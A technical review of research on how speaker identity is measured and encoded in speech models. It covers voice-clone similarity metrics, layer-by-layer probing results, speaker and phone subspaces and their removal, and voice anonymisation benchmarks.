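Yang and colleagues then subtracted the average distance between different stretches of the same speaker's original speech, because a speaker who varies a lot will be far from any clone. After this adjustment, the difference between the accent groups disappeared: with ECAPA-TDNN, the excess distance was 0.074 for accented speakers and 0.079 for standard ones. Yet 67 listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals. The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems had weakened the accents, which made the speech clearer but less like the person.

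The result is a good reason to rate accents separately, but the conflict between the distances and the listeners' ratings is less certain than it seems. The researchers adjusted the distances for each speaker's normal variation but didn't adjust the ratings in the same way, and before the adjustment the two measures agreed in direction. It would help to have listeners rate how alike two genuine recordings of the same accented speaker sound.

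The groups were also small. The difference of 0.005 for ECAPA-TDNN has a standard error of 0.025, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.05 in either direction, which is more than half of the excess distance. The accented and standard speakers came from different collections of recordings, so the groups may have differed in more than accent.

### Proposed repairs

Some fixes make the comparison fairer without replacing the embedding network. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend synthesising the same sentences as in the real recordings, which also keeps the lengths similar, and measuring the noise in both. Where the balance of frequencies differs, they adjust the synthetic speech to match the real speech. In their filter test, this brought most of the error rates back to about 50%, and the lowest was 44%. Yang, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the prompts, the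 test definition and the exact scoring method. The emotional references of Song and colleagues and the baseline adjustment for accented speakers also make the comparison fairer, by comparing a clone with the way its target normally varies.

Speaker embeddings capture pitch and timbre well but rhythm poorly, so comparing them in a better way can't recover much about rhythm. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore propose measuring rhythm separately. Their measure, U3D, uses HuBERT to cut speech into short units, then sorts the units into groups that roughly correspond to types of sound, such as vowels, stops and silence. It compares how long each type lasts in real and synthetic speech using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount that durations in one set would have to change to match the other.

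Two halves of one speaker's recordings differed by 2.15 on this measure, and randomly paired speakers differed by 21.53. Speakers with nearly the same speaking rate still differed by 18.40, so the measure captures more than speed. Most of the difference between speakers comes from silences. Without them, the averages are about 1.4 for halves of one speaker's recordings, 11.6 for random pairs and 7.7 for pairs matched for speaking rate. Pauses are part of how a person talks, but they also depend on the task and on how the files were trimmed, so the separate values are more informative than the average.

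The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to measure how alike voices sound could instead use a network trained with a prototypical loss, and would give up little or no verification accuracy. Embeddings with only three dimensions would be risky for judging voice clones, because a network that wrongly accepts a fifth of different-speaker pairs at its equal-error threshold could give a high score to a clone that resembles its target only in gender and pitch.

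Another option is to train on human ratings directly. VoxSim was built for this, and *SVSNet+* (2024) describes a model that learns to predict listeners' similarity scores from pairs of recordings. The data for *SVSNet+* come from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, including 30,864 ratings from the first. Such a model learns the preferences of particular listeners and the typical faults of the systems they heard. Current cloning systems have different faults, so the model needs to be tested on recordings from those systems too.

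*VIPBench* (2026) tests whether the pairs of voices that listeners most often take for one person are also the closest in a model's embedding space. It compares each of 100 speakers with four others, using both real recordings and voice clones, and judges significance by shuffling whole speakers instead of single pairs. Running the networks of Chen and colleagues on it would show whether those with lower effective dimensionality still agree more with listeners when the listeners, speakers and recordings are all different.

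## Which layers of a general speech model carry speaker identity?

Self-supervised models such as HuBERT have no designated layer for speaker embeddings, so researchers test each layer to find which ones carry speaker identity. Most find that the speaker is easiest to identify from the early or middle layers. Results conflict for the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used self-supervised model that learns to distinguish the correct sound unit for a masked stretch of speech from decoys.

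### How a layer-by-layer study works

The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled recordings through it and saves the output of every layer. These outputs usually include layer 0, the input to the first main layer, so a 12-layer model gives 13 sets of vectors. The researcher then pools the frames of each recording, usually by averaging, and trains a separate probe on each set to predict the speaker. Plotting the probes' accuracy on held-out recordings against depth shows at which layers a simple classifier identifies the speaker most accurately.

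Differences between layers are hard to interpret if the probes also differ in other ways. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) used the same training recordings, test recordings and initial probe weights at every layer. It also standardised each coordinate using only the training recordings, so the probe gained no information from the test set.

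Two baselines help interpret the probe's accuracy. The first is chance, which is one divided by the number of speakers when each speaker has the same number of recordings. The second is the accuracy of a probe trained on randomly shuffled speaker labels, which should be no better than chance on held-out data. A higher score suggests a fault in the experiment. For example, if each recording gets a random label and frames from the same recording end up in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well just by recognising the recording.

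Rahul and colleagues compared every layer with chance and with shuffled labels, but neither comparison shows what the model learned in training. Researchers can test that by probing an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights, but Rahul and colleagues did not. Pitch and the shape of the spectrum can survive random layers, and Kuhlmann and colleagues showed how well such simple properties can identify speakers. Untrained networks have identified speakers more accurately than the late layers of wav2vec 2.0.

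### Known speakers and new speakers

A speaker probe has one output for each person in its training data, so it can only identify those people. This closed-set test is easier than separating new speakers, because the probe can learn whichever features happen to distinguish those particular people.

Suppose a layer's vectors have 100 coordinates. The first is always 1 for the mother in the shared home and −1 for the father. The other 99 vary randomly between recordings, with a standard deviation of 1, and carry no information about the speaker. A linear probe trained on both parents can learn to use only the first coordinate and make no errors. But someone who compares distances without knowing which coordinate matters has to use all 100. The average squared distance is then 198 between recordings of the same parent and 202 between recordings of different parents, with a standard deviation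 of about 28 in both cases. The equal error rate is about 47%, barely better than chance.

A stricter test would train the comparison on some people and measure its equal error rate on others. Rahul and colleagues kept training and test speakers separate when they probed gender, dialect and pitch. They couldn't separate them for speaker identity, because a probe has no output for a person it wasn't trained on. A high score on their speaker test therefore doesn't show that a layer would separate new speakers.

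### Where speaker accuracy peaks

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT families. They averaged each recording's frames and used a nonlinear classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units as the probe. They trained it on 212,400 English recordings and validated it on another 23,603 from the same collections. The final test set had only 200 recordings, so the table gives the more precise validation accuracy for seven of the models.

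| Model | Main layers | Best layer for speaker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0-Base | 12 | 9 | 81.6% |
| HuBERT-Base | 12 | 4 | 71.7% |
| WavLM-Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8% |
| WavLM-Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6% |
| HuBERT-Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2% |
| WavLM-Large | 24 | 4 | 98.6% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 48 | 7 | 95.5% |

Speaker identity was usually easiest to predict from an early layer. Pitch was easiest to predict at layer 0 or 1 in all 11 models, and tempo at much later layers. Gender was easy to predict at every layer.

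In WavLM-Base, layer 0 is the output of a convolutional network that processes short stretches of sound. The 12 main layers combine information across the whole recording, but none of them made the speaker easier to identify. The probe may therefore have used mostly the average sound of the voice.

In the detailed results from Chiu and colleagues, speaker accuracy mostly keeps falling towards the last layers, but it rises again in the final layers of some Large and XLarge models, so the last layers don't always discard speaker identity. In September 2025, Chiu and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that the final layers suppress speaker identity, while another version of the abstract focuses on its recovery in larger models. Each description fits some of the models.

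The exact accuracies also depend on how the researchers trained the probe. Each round of training went through the data once in batches of 1,024, which gives about 207 updates. With so little training, a layer that contains plenty of information about the speaker may still score badly because the probe needs longer to learn from it.

Results from other methods also point to the earlier layers. *INSPIRE* (2026) tested layers of HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large on retrieving recordings from VCTK, a collection of speech from many English speakers. Performance peaked in the lower to middle layers and then declined. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues measured how strongly the main directions of variance in each layer correlated with properties of the voice. For most properties, the correlations peaked within layers 1 to 10 and fell in later layers.

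Some researchers train a weighted sum of all the layers instead of a probe for each one, and take a large weight to mean that the layer matters. *VARAN* (2025) describes earlier work in which WavLM's early and middle layers received the largest weights on speaker tasks, but it also cites evidence that such weights don't correlate with how well each layer performs alone. One possible reason is that neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so training can give one layer a large weight and an equally good neighbour a small one.

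The choice of layer can also change which model appears best. Elbanna trained linear classifiers to identify the speakers in VoxCeleb1. Two other models led until the comparison included the best layers of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec. HuBERT's best layer then came first with 89.7%, about 15 points ahead of the next model. A researcher who tests only the last layer of each model could therefore pick the wrong model for a speaker task.

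### Clustering without a trained classifier

Riera and colleagues measured clustering directly from distances, because a trained classifier may transform the vectors in ways that hide how the model arranges them. They averaged the frames within each phone, so each point was a single speech sound rather than a whole recording. For each point $x$, they ranked all the other points by distance, with the nearest first. If $n_1$ of these points come from the same speaker and $n_2$ from different speakers, there are $n_1n_2$ ways to compare a same-speaker point with a different-speaker point. Let $w$ be the number of these comparisons in which the same-speaker point is closer to $x$. The score is

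$$U_x = \frac{\max(w,\ n_1n_2 - w)}{n_1n_2}$$

Suppose a point's first and third nearest neighbours come from the same speaker as the point, and its second, fourth and fifth come from other speakers. The same-speaker neighbour is closer in five of the six comparisons, so the point's score is 5/6. AvgU, the average score over all points, ranges from 0.5 to 1.

Because the score takes the maximum, it would still be 5/6 if the same-speaker points ranked third and fifth instead, even though they would then be closer in only one of the six comparisons. Random variation in either direction therefore pushes the average above 0.5, even when the vectors contain no information about the speaker. This makes AvgU more useful for comparing layers than for showing that any one layer separates speakers.

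The researchers tested six self-supervised models on native and non-native English speech. Speaker clustering was strongest in the first layers of HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec and declined in later layers. It rose in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and DeCoAR2.

Riera and colleagues attribute differences like these mainly to what each model learns to predict. DeCoAR2 reconstructs missing parts of a spectrogram, which contains details of the voice, so it makes sense that its last layers keep those details. HuBERT and WavLM predict cluster labels, which depend less on the voice. This explanation works less well for wav2vec 2.0, which learns its own targets during training.

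Clustering by speaker also traded off against clustering by phone. If a layer puts everyone's "ee" sounds close together, for example, the speakers overlap. The trade-off should matter less for whole recordings, because averaging over many phones cancels much of their effect. A decline in speaker clustering also doesn't mean that the speaker information has gone, because a linear probe can detect the speaker along one direction and the phone along another.

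Even so, models with higher clustering scores tended to do better on a trained task. Each model's highest speaker AvgU had a correlation of 0.75 with its published speaker identification accuracy (p = 0.05). The comparison covers only a handful of models, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

### Why the results for wav2vec 2.0 conflict

Two studies of the base version of wav2vec 2.0 that used the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech disagree most sharply. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, trained linear probes on every layer of several models and found that speaker accuracy decreased in deeper layers. But *Beyond Decodability* found that speaker accuracy in wav2vec 2.0 was highest at the last layer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives every speaker or phone equal weight.

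| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| 11 | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

Speaker accuracy dips in the middle layers, where phone accuracy is highest. The clustering scores show a similar trade-off. The high speaker accuracy at layer 12 fits the rise in speaker clustering that Riera and colleagues found in the last layers of this model. Chiu and colleagues found the best speaker accuracy at layer 9, later than in the other Base models.

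Pooling, or averaging across frames, explains part of the pattern. The probes in *Beyond Decodability* used a single frame to identify the speaker. A frame at layer 0 covers only a tiny piece of one speech sound, so it reveals little about the voice. If the frames vary independently, averaging 100 of them reduces the random variation tenfold. In later layers, each frame already contains information from the rest of the recording, so averaging adds less. Pooling should therefore help the early layers most. This may be why layer 0 was the best layer of WavLM-Base in Chiu and colleagues' pooled test but the worst layer of wav2vec 2.0 in the single-frame test.

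But pooling can't easily explain a decline at the end. A linear probe's score for an average vector is the average of its scores for the individual frames. If single frames at layer 12 identify the speaker about 95% of the time, the average vector should usually do at least as well.

**Probe training** is a more likely explanation for the results in the last layers. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda measured how evenly the vectors within a recording used the available directions. In most models, this evenness declined only slightly with depth, but in wav2vec 2.0 it collapsed around layer 11, where a few directions accounted for most of the variance. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained their probes step by step and stopped early, so the probes may not have learned to use speaker information in the directions with less variance. *Beyond Decodability* used ridge classifiers, whose weights come from solving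 an equation, and searched over a wide range of regularisation strengths. Training both kinds of probe on the same rescaled vectors would test this explanation.

**The split between training and test data** could have had the opposite effect. *Beyond Decodability* sampled up to 15 frames per recording and made a random 80:20 split that balanced the speakers. If frames from one recording were in both sets, the probe could use properties of that recording as well as the voice. This would inflate the later layers' scores most, because their frames contain more information from the whole recording.

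The two studies used the same corpus, so differences in the test data can't explain much of their disagreement. The amount of training data seems to matter less than the size of the speech model. In the tests of Chiu and colleagues, WavLM-Base-Plus's best speaker accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than WavLM-Base's, though it was trained on 94,000 hours of audio instead of 960. For UniSpeech-SAT, accuracy fell from 81.3% with the Base version to 77.9% with Base-Plus. WavLM-Large reached 98.6%, and UniSpeech-SAT-Large reached 96.5%.

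Some of that gain may come from the larger input to the probe, which gets 1,024 coordinates from the Large models instead of 768. However, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found a similar pattern using measures that need no probe. The layers of WavLM-Base and WavLM-Base-Plus changed with depth in nearly the same way, while those of WavLM-Large changed quite differently. Size may therefore help explain why speaker accuracy recovers in the late layers of some large models, although neither study shows what causes the recovery.

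Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also tested whether different layers encode the voice in the same form. They trained a decoder to reconstruct speech from one layer, gave it vectors from another, and measured how much the result still sounded like the speaker. The voice was less stable across distant layers than the spoken content. Decoders trained on early layers failed on deep ones, but those trained on deep layers worked fairly well on earlier ones. A probe may therefore fail on a layer it wasn't trained on even if the speaker's identity is still there, which is why researchers train a new probe for each layer.

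### Gemma-4-12B, a language model without an audio encoder

Unlike most audio language models, Google's Gemma-4-12B has no separate audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, and a single linear step converts each piece into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The language model's 48 layers do the rest of the processing.

Rahul and colleagues probed all 49 representations, from the input vectors at layer 0 to the output of layer 48. They used 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a corpus of read English sentences, and gave the model only the audio, with no question or instruction. They averaged the vectors over each recording to probe for speaker and gender, and probed individual vectors for pitch and phones.

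| Property (measure) | Best layer | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch ($R^2$) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender (F-score) | 8 | 0.998 | at least 0.948 | 0.998 |
| Phone (F-score) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Speaker accuracy stayed within 5% of its maximum from layer 3 to layer 8, so layer 6 isn't special. The order of features is similar to that in many self-supervised models, with pitch and speaker identity appearing in earlier layers than phones. However, speaker accuracy later falls much more steeply than in those models, from almost perfect to nearly the chance rate of 0.2%.

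The speaker probe had 3,840 coordinates but only about 3,700 training recordings. With more coordinates than recordings, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Accuracy on the training recordings would therefore be meaningless, so the evidence comes from the held-out recordings and the shuffled-label controls.

Accuracy in the deeper layers is about what a probe could get from crude attributes of the voice. TIMIT's training set has 462 speakers with ten recordings each. A probe that could only tell men from women would do best by always guessing the same man for male voices and the same woman for female ones. It would be right for two of the 462 speakers, or 0.4% of the time, which is the accuracy at layer 48. The 1.6% accuracy at layer 24 is about what a probe would get if it could only sort voices into seven groups.

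The gender score stays within 5% of its maximum continuously only from layer 1 to layer 33, yet it is 0.998 at layer 48. Either the score dips and recovers between layers 33 and 48, or one of the figures is wrong.

Gemma may still be able to use the speaker's identity when it answers, even if probe accuracy falls. In this kind of language model, the vectors for a question that follows the audio can draw on the audio vectors at every layer. Information about the speaker could pass to the question's vectors around layer 6, long before it disappears from the audio vectors. Rahul and colleagues describe where a probe can read each property but don't claim that the model uses it. Models with separate encoders, such as Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, lose speaker information internally, and they also need tests of whether they use it.

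### How much of a layer depends on the speaker?

In the example of the two parents, a linear probe identified them perfectly, but their identity affected only one of the 100 coordinates. All the coordinates had equal variance, so the speaker accounted for 1% of the total variance. A linear probe's accuracy can't show that share, but the encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* estimates it by predicting the model's vectors from known features of the speech.

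Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, predicts each frame's vector from a list of features. These include 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probabilities of different phones, and properties of the words and grammar. The speaker enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that person's position, which in effect lets the regression learn an offset for each speaker. The error measure is the unexplained variance:

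$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the vectors around their mean. The researchers then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and measure how much UV rises. For example, if UV rose from 0.40 to 0.43 without the speaker features and to 0.55 without the phone features, the phones would contribute five times as much as the speaker.

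In the base version of wav2vec 2.0, the speaker contributed less than either the acoustic or the phonetic features at every layer, even layer 12, where the ordinary probe identified the speaker from single frames with 94.5% accuracy. The speaker contributed even less in a version tuned for speech recognition, which has to recognise the same words in different voices.

The results were very different in a version of the model that the researchers tuned to identify speakers. The regression explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12 when it included the speaker feature, but almost none in the upper layers without it. Acoustic and phonetic features added hardly anything from about layer 7 onwards, even though an ordinary probe could still identify phones from the top layers with some success.

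Shuffling a group of features, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave nearly the same results as removing it, so these effects didn't come merely from giving the regression fewer inputs. The size of a group still matters, though. Compressing the word features from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their measured contribution to about 57% of its original value. Comparisons of the same feature across models are therefore more reliable than comparisons between features.

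The speaker's measured contribution also excludes whatever it shares with the other features. If two people differ only in average pitch, the acoustic measurements may already account for much of the difference, so removing the speaker feature changes little. The measure would therefore underestimate the total effect of the voice for anyone who regards pitch as part of identity.

The dataset used for tuning may also matter. Another version of wav2vec 2.0, tuned to identify speakers in VoxCeleb, looked much like the base model when the researchers tested it on LibriSpeech. They suggest that the change of dataset or a different tuning process could be responsible. A different tuning process is plausible because this version comes from SUPERB, a benchmark that normally trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen speech model. If the speech model stayed frozen, its layers would be the same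 as the base model's.

The model the researchers tuned themselves had the opposite advantage, because they tuned and probed it on the same 100-hour part of LibriSpeech. Speaker identity may dominate its upper layers so strongly partly because it had already learned to identify those particular people. Probing it on LibriSpeech readers absent from its training data would show how much of the effect extends to new voices.

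## Can speaker identity be isolated in the representation and removed?

In wav2vec 2.0, a linear probe could identify the speaker from a single frame of the last layer, yet *Beyond Decodability* attributed only a small part of that layer's variance to the speaker. The speaker information may therefore lie along a few directions. If so, an engineer could delete those directions and keep the words. A family could then send recordings to the maker of its voice assistant without revealing who had spoken. The same deletion could serve as an ablation to test whether the assistant's answers depend on the speaker.

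### Finding the speaker directions

Who is speaking varies independently of what is said. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) reasoned that a model that predicts speech efficiently should therefore store the two in separate subspaces. They tested this on models that predict upcoming frames from past ones. The largest, CPC-big, was trained on 6,000 hours of audio to pick the true upcoming frame from a set of decoys by the same speaker, so the task didn't directly reward encoding speaker identity. Even so, a linear probe given a single frame identified which of 40 speakers it came from with 99.55% accuracy.

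To find the speaker directions, the researchers averaged the frame vectors from each of the 40 speakers and ran principal component analysis on these centroids. They did the same for 39 phones to find the phone directions. For each of the 20 main speaker directions, they then found the phone direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. These similarities averaged 0.13, and the highest was 0.26.

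The average of 0.13 is close to what chance would give. CPC-big's vectors have 512 coordinates, and random directions in so large a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The typical absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.035, and the highest absolute cosine between one random direction and 39 others would average about 0.11. The highest value, 0.26, is well above chance, so at least one speaker direction overlaps with the phones. Near-orthogonality is informative only if speaker and phone directions could easily have overlapped much more. Comparisons with untrained networks can show whether they could have.

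The researchers also averaged the frames for every combination of speaker and phone and found the main directions along which those averages varied. Ten of the top 13 matched only phone directions, and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both, separating men from women while also keeping the phones in a consistent order. Speaker and phone information is therefore not completely separate, and gender is part of the overlap.

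This analysis included about as many speakers as phones, yet nearly all the leading directions belonged to phones. The speakers' averages evidently differ from one another much less than the phones' averages do, which agrees with the small share of variance that *Beyond Decodability* attributed to the speaker in another model.

### Projecting them out

To remove a direction $v$ of length one from a vector $z$, measure how far $z$ extends along $v$ and subtract that much of $v$:

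$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

If a representation is $z = (2, 1)$ and the speaker direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $z$ leaves $z' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Another vector that differs from $z$ only along $v$, such as $(3.8, 3.4)$, also becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$, so no classifier can tell the two apart afterwards. Repeating the step for several perpendicular speaker directions removes the whole subspace they span, which Liu and colleagues call collapsing the speaker subspace.

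A linear probe for phones and an ABX test measured how removing speaker information affected the representation of speech sounds. The ABX test takes two short sequences that differ in one sound, such as "aba" and "apa", and checks which is closer to a third. It uses only distances, with no trained classifier. In the harder version, the third sequence comes from a different speaker. The table gives the error rates for CPC-big and compares projection with the simpler method of subtracting an average.

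| Treatment | Speaker error | Phone error | ABX, same speaker | ABX, across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 25.18% | 3.38% | 4.11% |
| Subtract each speaker's average | 76.07% | 25.19% | 3.39% | 3.97% |
| Remove 40 directions from the same speakers | 82.30% | 25.37% | 3.24% | 3.77% |
| Subtract each recording's average | 69.04% | – | 3.44% | 4.03% |
| Remove 57 directions from other speakers | 65.52% | – | 3.14% | 3.80% |

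The phone probe's error hardly changed, because a linear probe can already give the speaker directions a weight of zero. Distances depend on every direction, so removing the speaker directions reduced the errors across speakers by about 8%. On a separate test set of 40 speakers, removing directions found from the other speakers reduced the error across speakers from 4.22% to 4.01%.

However, subtracting averages removed a similar amount of speaker information without using a subspace. It shifts each speaker's vectors by a fixed amount and leaves all 512 dimensions in place. The large rise in speaker error is therefore weak evidence for separate subspaces. The improvement in ABX scores is better evidence, although in APC, a smaller model, subtracting averages gave lower ABX errors across speakers than projection did.

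### What the remaining accuracy means

With 40 speakers, random guessing has an error rate of 97.5%. The probe's error rate of 82.3% means it still chose the right speaker 17.7% of the time, about seven times as often as chance. When the directions came from other speakers, it was right 34.5% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as chance.

These accuracies are also for single frames, which arrive every 10 milliseconds. Suppose the probe's predictions for 100 frames, or one second of speech, are counted as votes, with 34.5% correct and the mistakes spread evenly over the other 39 speakers. The right speaker would get about 34 votes and each of the others fewer than two. Voting would help less on real speech, because frames are not independent and mistakes favour similar voices. But the probe could still identify the speaker far more often from one second of speech than from a single frame.

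Some of the difference between 17.7% and 34.5% arises because new speakers vary in ways that the original speakers didn't. The researchers computed the second set of directions from 251 people. After about the first 50, removing more directions raised the speaker error only slowly and began to increase the ABX errors. The later directions seem to describe peculiarities of those 251 people more than differences between speakers in general.

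The 17.7% is harder to explain. Removing all 40 directions makes the 40 centroids coincide. In theory, a fully trained linear probe can then learn nothing from the frames used to compute those centroids. LEACE, a later erasure method, relies on this fact. The probe's frames may have differed slightly from the centroids' frames, for example in whether they included silences, or the probe's training may have stopped too early.

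Even if a linear probe identified speakers no better than chance, the representation could still contain speaker information. In the earlier example, a classifier with a hidden layer can separate the two speakers but a linear probe can't. Both speakers' vectors average (0, 0), so there is no speaker direction to remove. Something similar could happen in speech if one person's vowels and consonants differ from the norm in opposite directions and the differences cancel in the average. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which can't rule this out.

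### One number for the overlap

Comparing 40 speaker directions with 39 phone directions produces a large grid of cosines that gives major and trivial directions equal weight. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a single score, Cumulative Residual Variance (CRV), that accounts for how much variance each direction explains.

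To compute it, remove the speaker directions from the phone centroids one at a time, starting with the largest, and record how much of the phones' variance survives. Let $w_k$ be the share of the speakers' variance that lies along direction $k$, and $r_k$ the share of the phones' variance that is left after removing the first $k$ directions. The researchers define the score as the area under a curve, which works out as

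$$\text{CRV} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Suppose speakers vary along two directions that hold 80% and 20% of their variance. If 30% of the phones' variance lies along the larger direction and none along the smaller, then 70% remains after each step, and the CRV is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.7$. If the 30% lies along the smaller direction instead, all of the phones' variance remains after the first step and 70% after the second, so the CRV is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$. With no overlap, the CRV is 1. Swapping the roles of speakers and phones generally gives a different score.

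The same calculation can compare a set of centroids with itself. In that case, $r_k$ is just the share of variance in the later directions, and the sum simplifies to

$$\text{self-CRV} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimensionality. Centroids that vary along a single direction score 0, and centroids spread evenly over many directions approach 0.5. Self-CRV therefore ranks layers in exactly the same order as effective dimensionality does. It measures only how evenly the centroids spread over the directions, and multiplying all the distances between them by ten wouldn't change it.

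### Is the arrangement learned?

Mohamed and colleagues computed these scores for every layer of six trained models: CPC-big, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and two versions of WavLM. For comparison, they also scored untrained versions of HuBERT and CPC-big, which had random weights, and a plain description of the sound spectrum.

Speaker and phone directions were highly orthogonal in all six trained models. In the untrained CPC-big, the two largest speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two largest phone directions, and removing those speaker directions also removed much of the phone variance. The plain spectrum fell between the trained and untrained models. The original cosines needed this comparison because speakers and phones overlap in the raw sound, and a network with random weights can preserve or even strengthen that overlap. Something in CPC-big's training must therefore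 have separated them.

The result for HuBERT is less clear because the untrained version also reached a fairly high orthogonality score in its last layers, though it was still lower than the trained models' scores. Part of what looks like learned organisation in HuBERT may therefore come from the network's design.

Untrained networks also set a high baseline for speaker accuracy. A linear probe identified speakers better from their later layers than from their earlier ones, perhaps because later layers mix in more of the recording, much like averaging. The probe did worse on the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec than on the untrained networks. This finding may not apply to the purely self-supervised versions of these models, because the researchers label both models "base-960h", which is also the name of public versions that developers trained further to transcribe speech. If the researchers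 used those versions, that would help explain why *Beyond Decodability* found the opposite pattern in the last layer of wav2vec 2.0.

### What the spread of the centroids predicts

Phones were easiest to classify in layers where their centroids (the average representation of each phone) spread evenly over many directions. Across all layers of all models, the rank correlation between the centroids' self-CRV, which measures this spread, and phone probe accuracy was 0.94. Pooling the models inflates this figure a little because it includes the contrast between trained and untrained networks. Within single trained models, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.9.

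Orthogonality between phones and speakers was a weaker predictor of phone accuracy, with a pooled correlation of 0.54. Within the five HuBERT-type models, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. It was 1.0 in CPC-big, but that model has only four main layers, so there were few layers to rank.

The same approach failed for speakers. The evenness of the speaker centroids was significantly correlated with speaker accuracy only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, and not across the trained models as a group. The orthogonality score with the roles swapped wasn't significantly correlated with speaker accuracy in any single model. Researchers therefore can't infer that a layer identifies speakers well from finding its speaker centroids spread evenly over many directions.

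Accuracy also depends on how far apart the centroids are and how widely each speaker's frames scatter around their centroid, and evenness measures neither. But this is equally true of phones, where evenness predicted accuracy very well, so it can't be the whole explanation. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models' designers had speech recognition in mind, so training may organise phones much more than speakers. The scores fit this, as training changed the geometry of the phone centroids far more than that of the speaker centroids.

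### Other information in the same frame

A frame's vector also contains information about neighbouring sounds, which a model has to keep separate from information about the current one. If the model used a single direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes "b" from "p", and added up the voicing of the current and previous sounds along it, a middling value could mean that either sound was voiced. Using a separate direction for each position lets the model distinguish the two cases.

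Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested for this in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They took the frame at the centre of each phone. To compute a voicing vector for the current sound, they subtracted the average of the unvoiced frames from the average of the voiced ones. They then grouped the same frames by whether the previous sound was voiced and subtracted again. They repeated this for eight properties of sounds and five positions, from two sounds back to two sounds ahead.

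Vectors for different positions were close to orthogonal in every layer of all three models, much more so than vectors for the same position. Part of that difference is expected, because properties at one position constrain each other. For example, no vowel is both high and low, so the vectors for those two properties point in nearly opposite directions. It is more informative to compare the same property at two positions, such as the voicing of the current and previous sounds. The models could have used one direction for both positions, but they mostly used different ones.

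Choi and colleagues also concluded that one of their tests underestimates how much context a frame contains. They first tested whether adding and subtracting vectors could turn one sound into another, such as "p" into "b" by adding the difference between "d" and "t". This worked for the current sound and its immediate neighbours, but the success rate was near zero for sounds two places away. The averaged vectors still showed the same organised pattern at that distance, but it was smaller.

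They see their results and those for speakers as examples of a common principle, that different kinds of information are stored in separate subspaces. But they didn't measure speaker information. It is an open question whether removing the speaker directions would leave information about neighbouring sounds intact.

### Voice anonymisation as a test

Voice anonymisation tries to remove speaker identity from recordings. A system re-creates speech with the same words in another voice, and researchers check whether a speaker recognition network can still link the output to the original person. This is a practical way to test whether speakers can still be identified when their embeddings are no longer separated.

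The main benchmark is the VoicePrivacy Challenge, which began in 2020. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition, in which teams had to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words and the emotion. A call centre might want this if it sends recordings to an outside company for analysis. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. Each system had to choose the new voice for every recording independently or use one voice for everybody.

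Many systems replace the speaker embedding. One of the organisers' example systems, B1, splits speech into its content, its pitch and an x-vector. It picks the 200 x-vectors furthest from the original in a pool of other speakers and averages a random 100 of them. By the usual distance measures, this average is far from the original x-vector. But B1 synthesises the new speech from the original content features and pitch as well, and these may also carry traces of the speaker.

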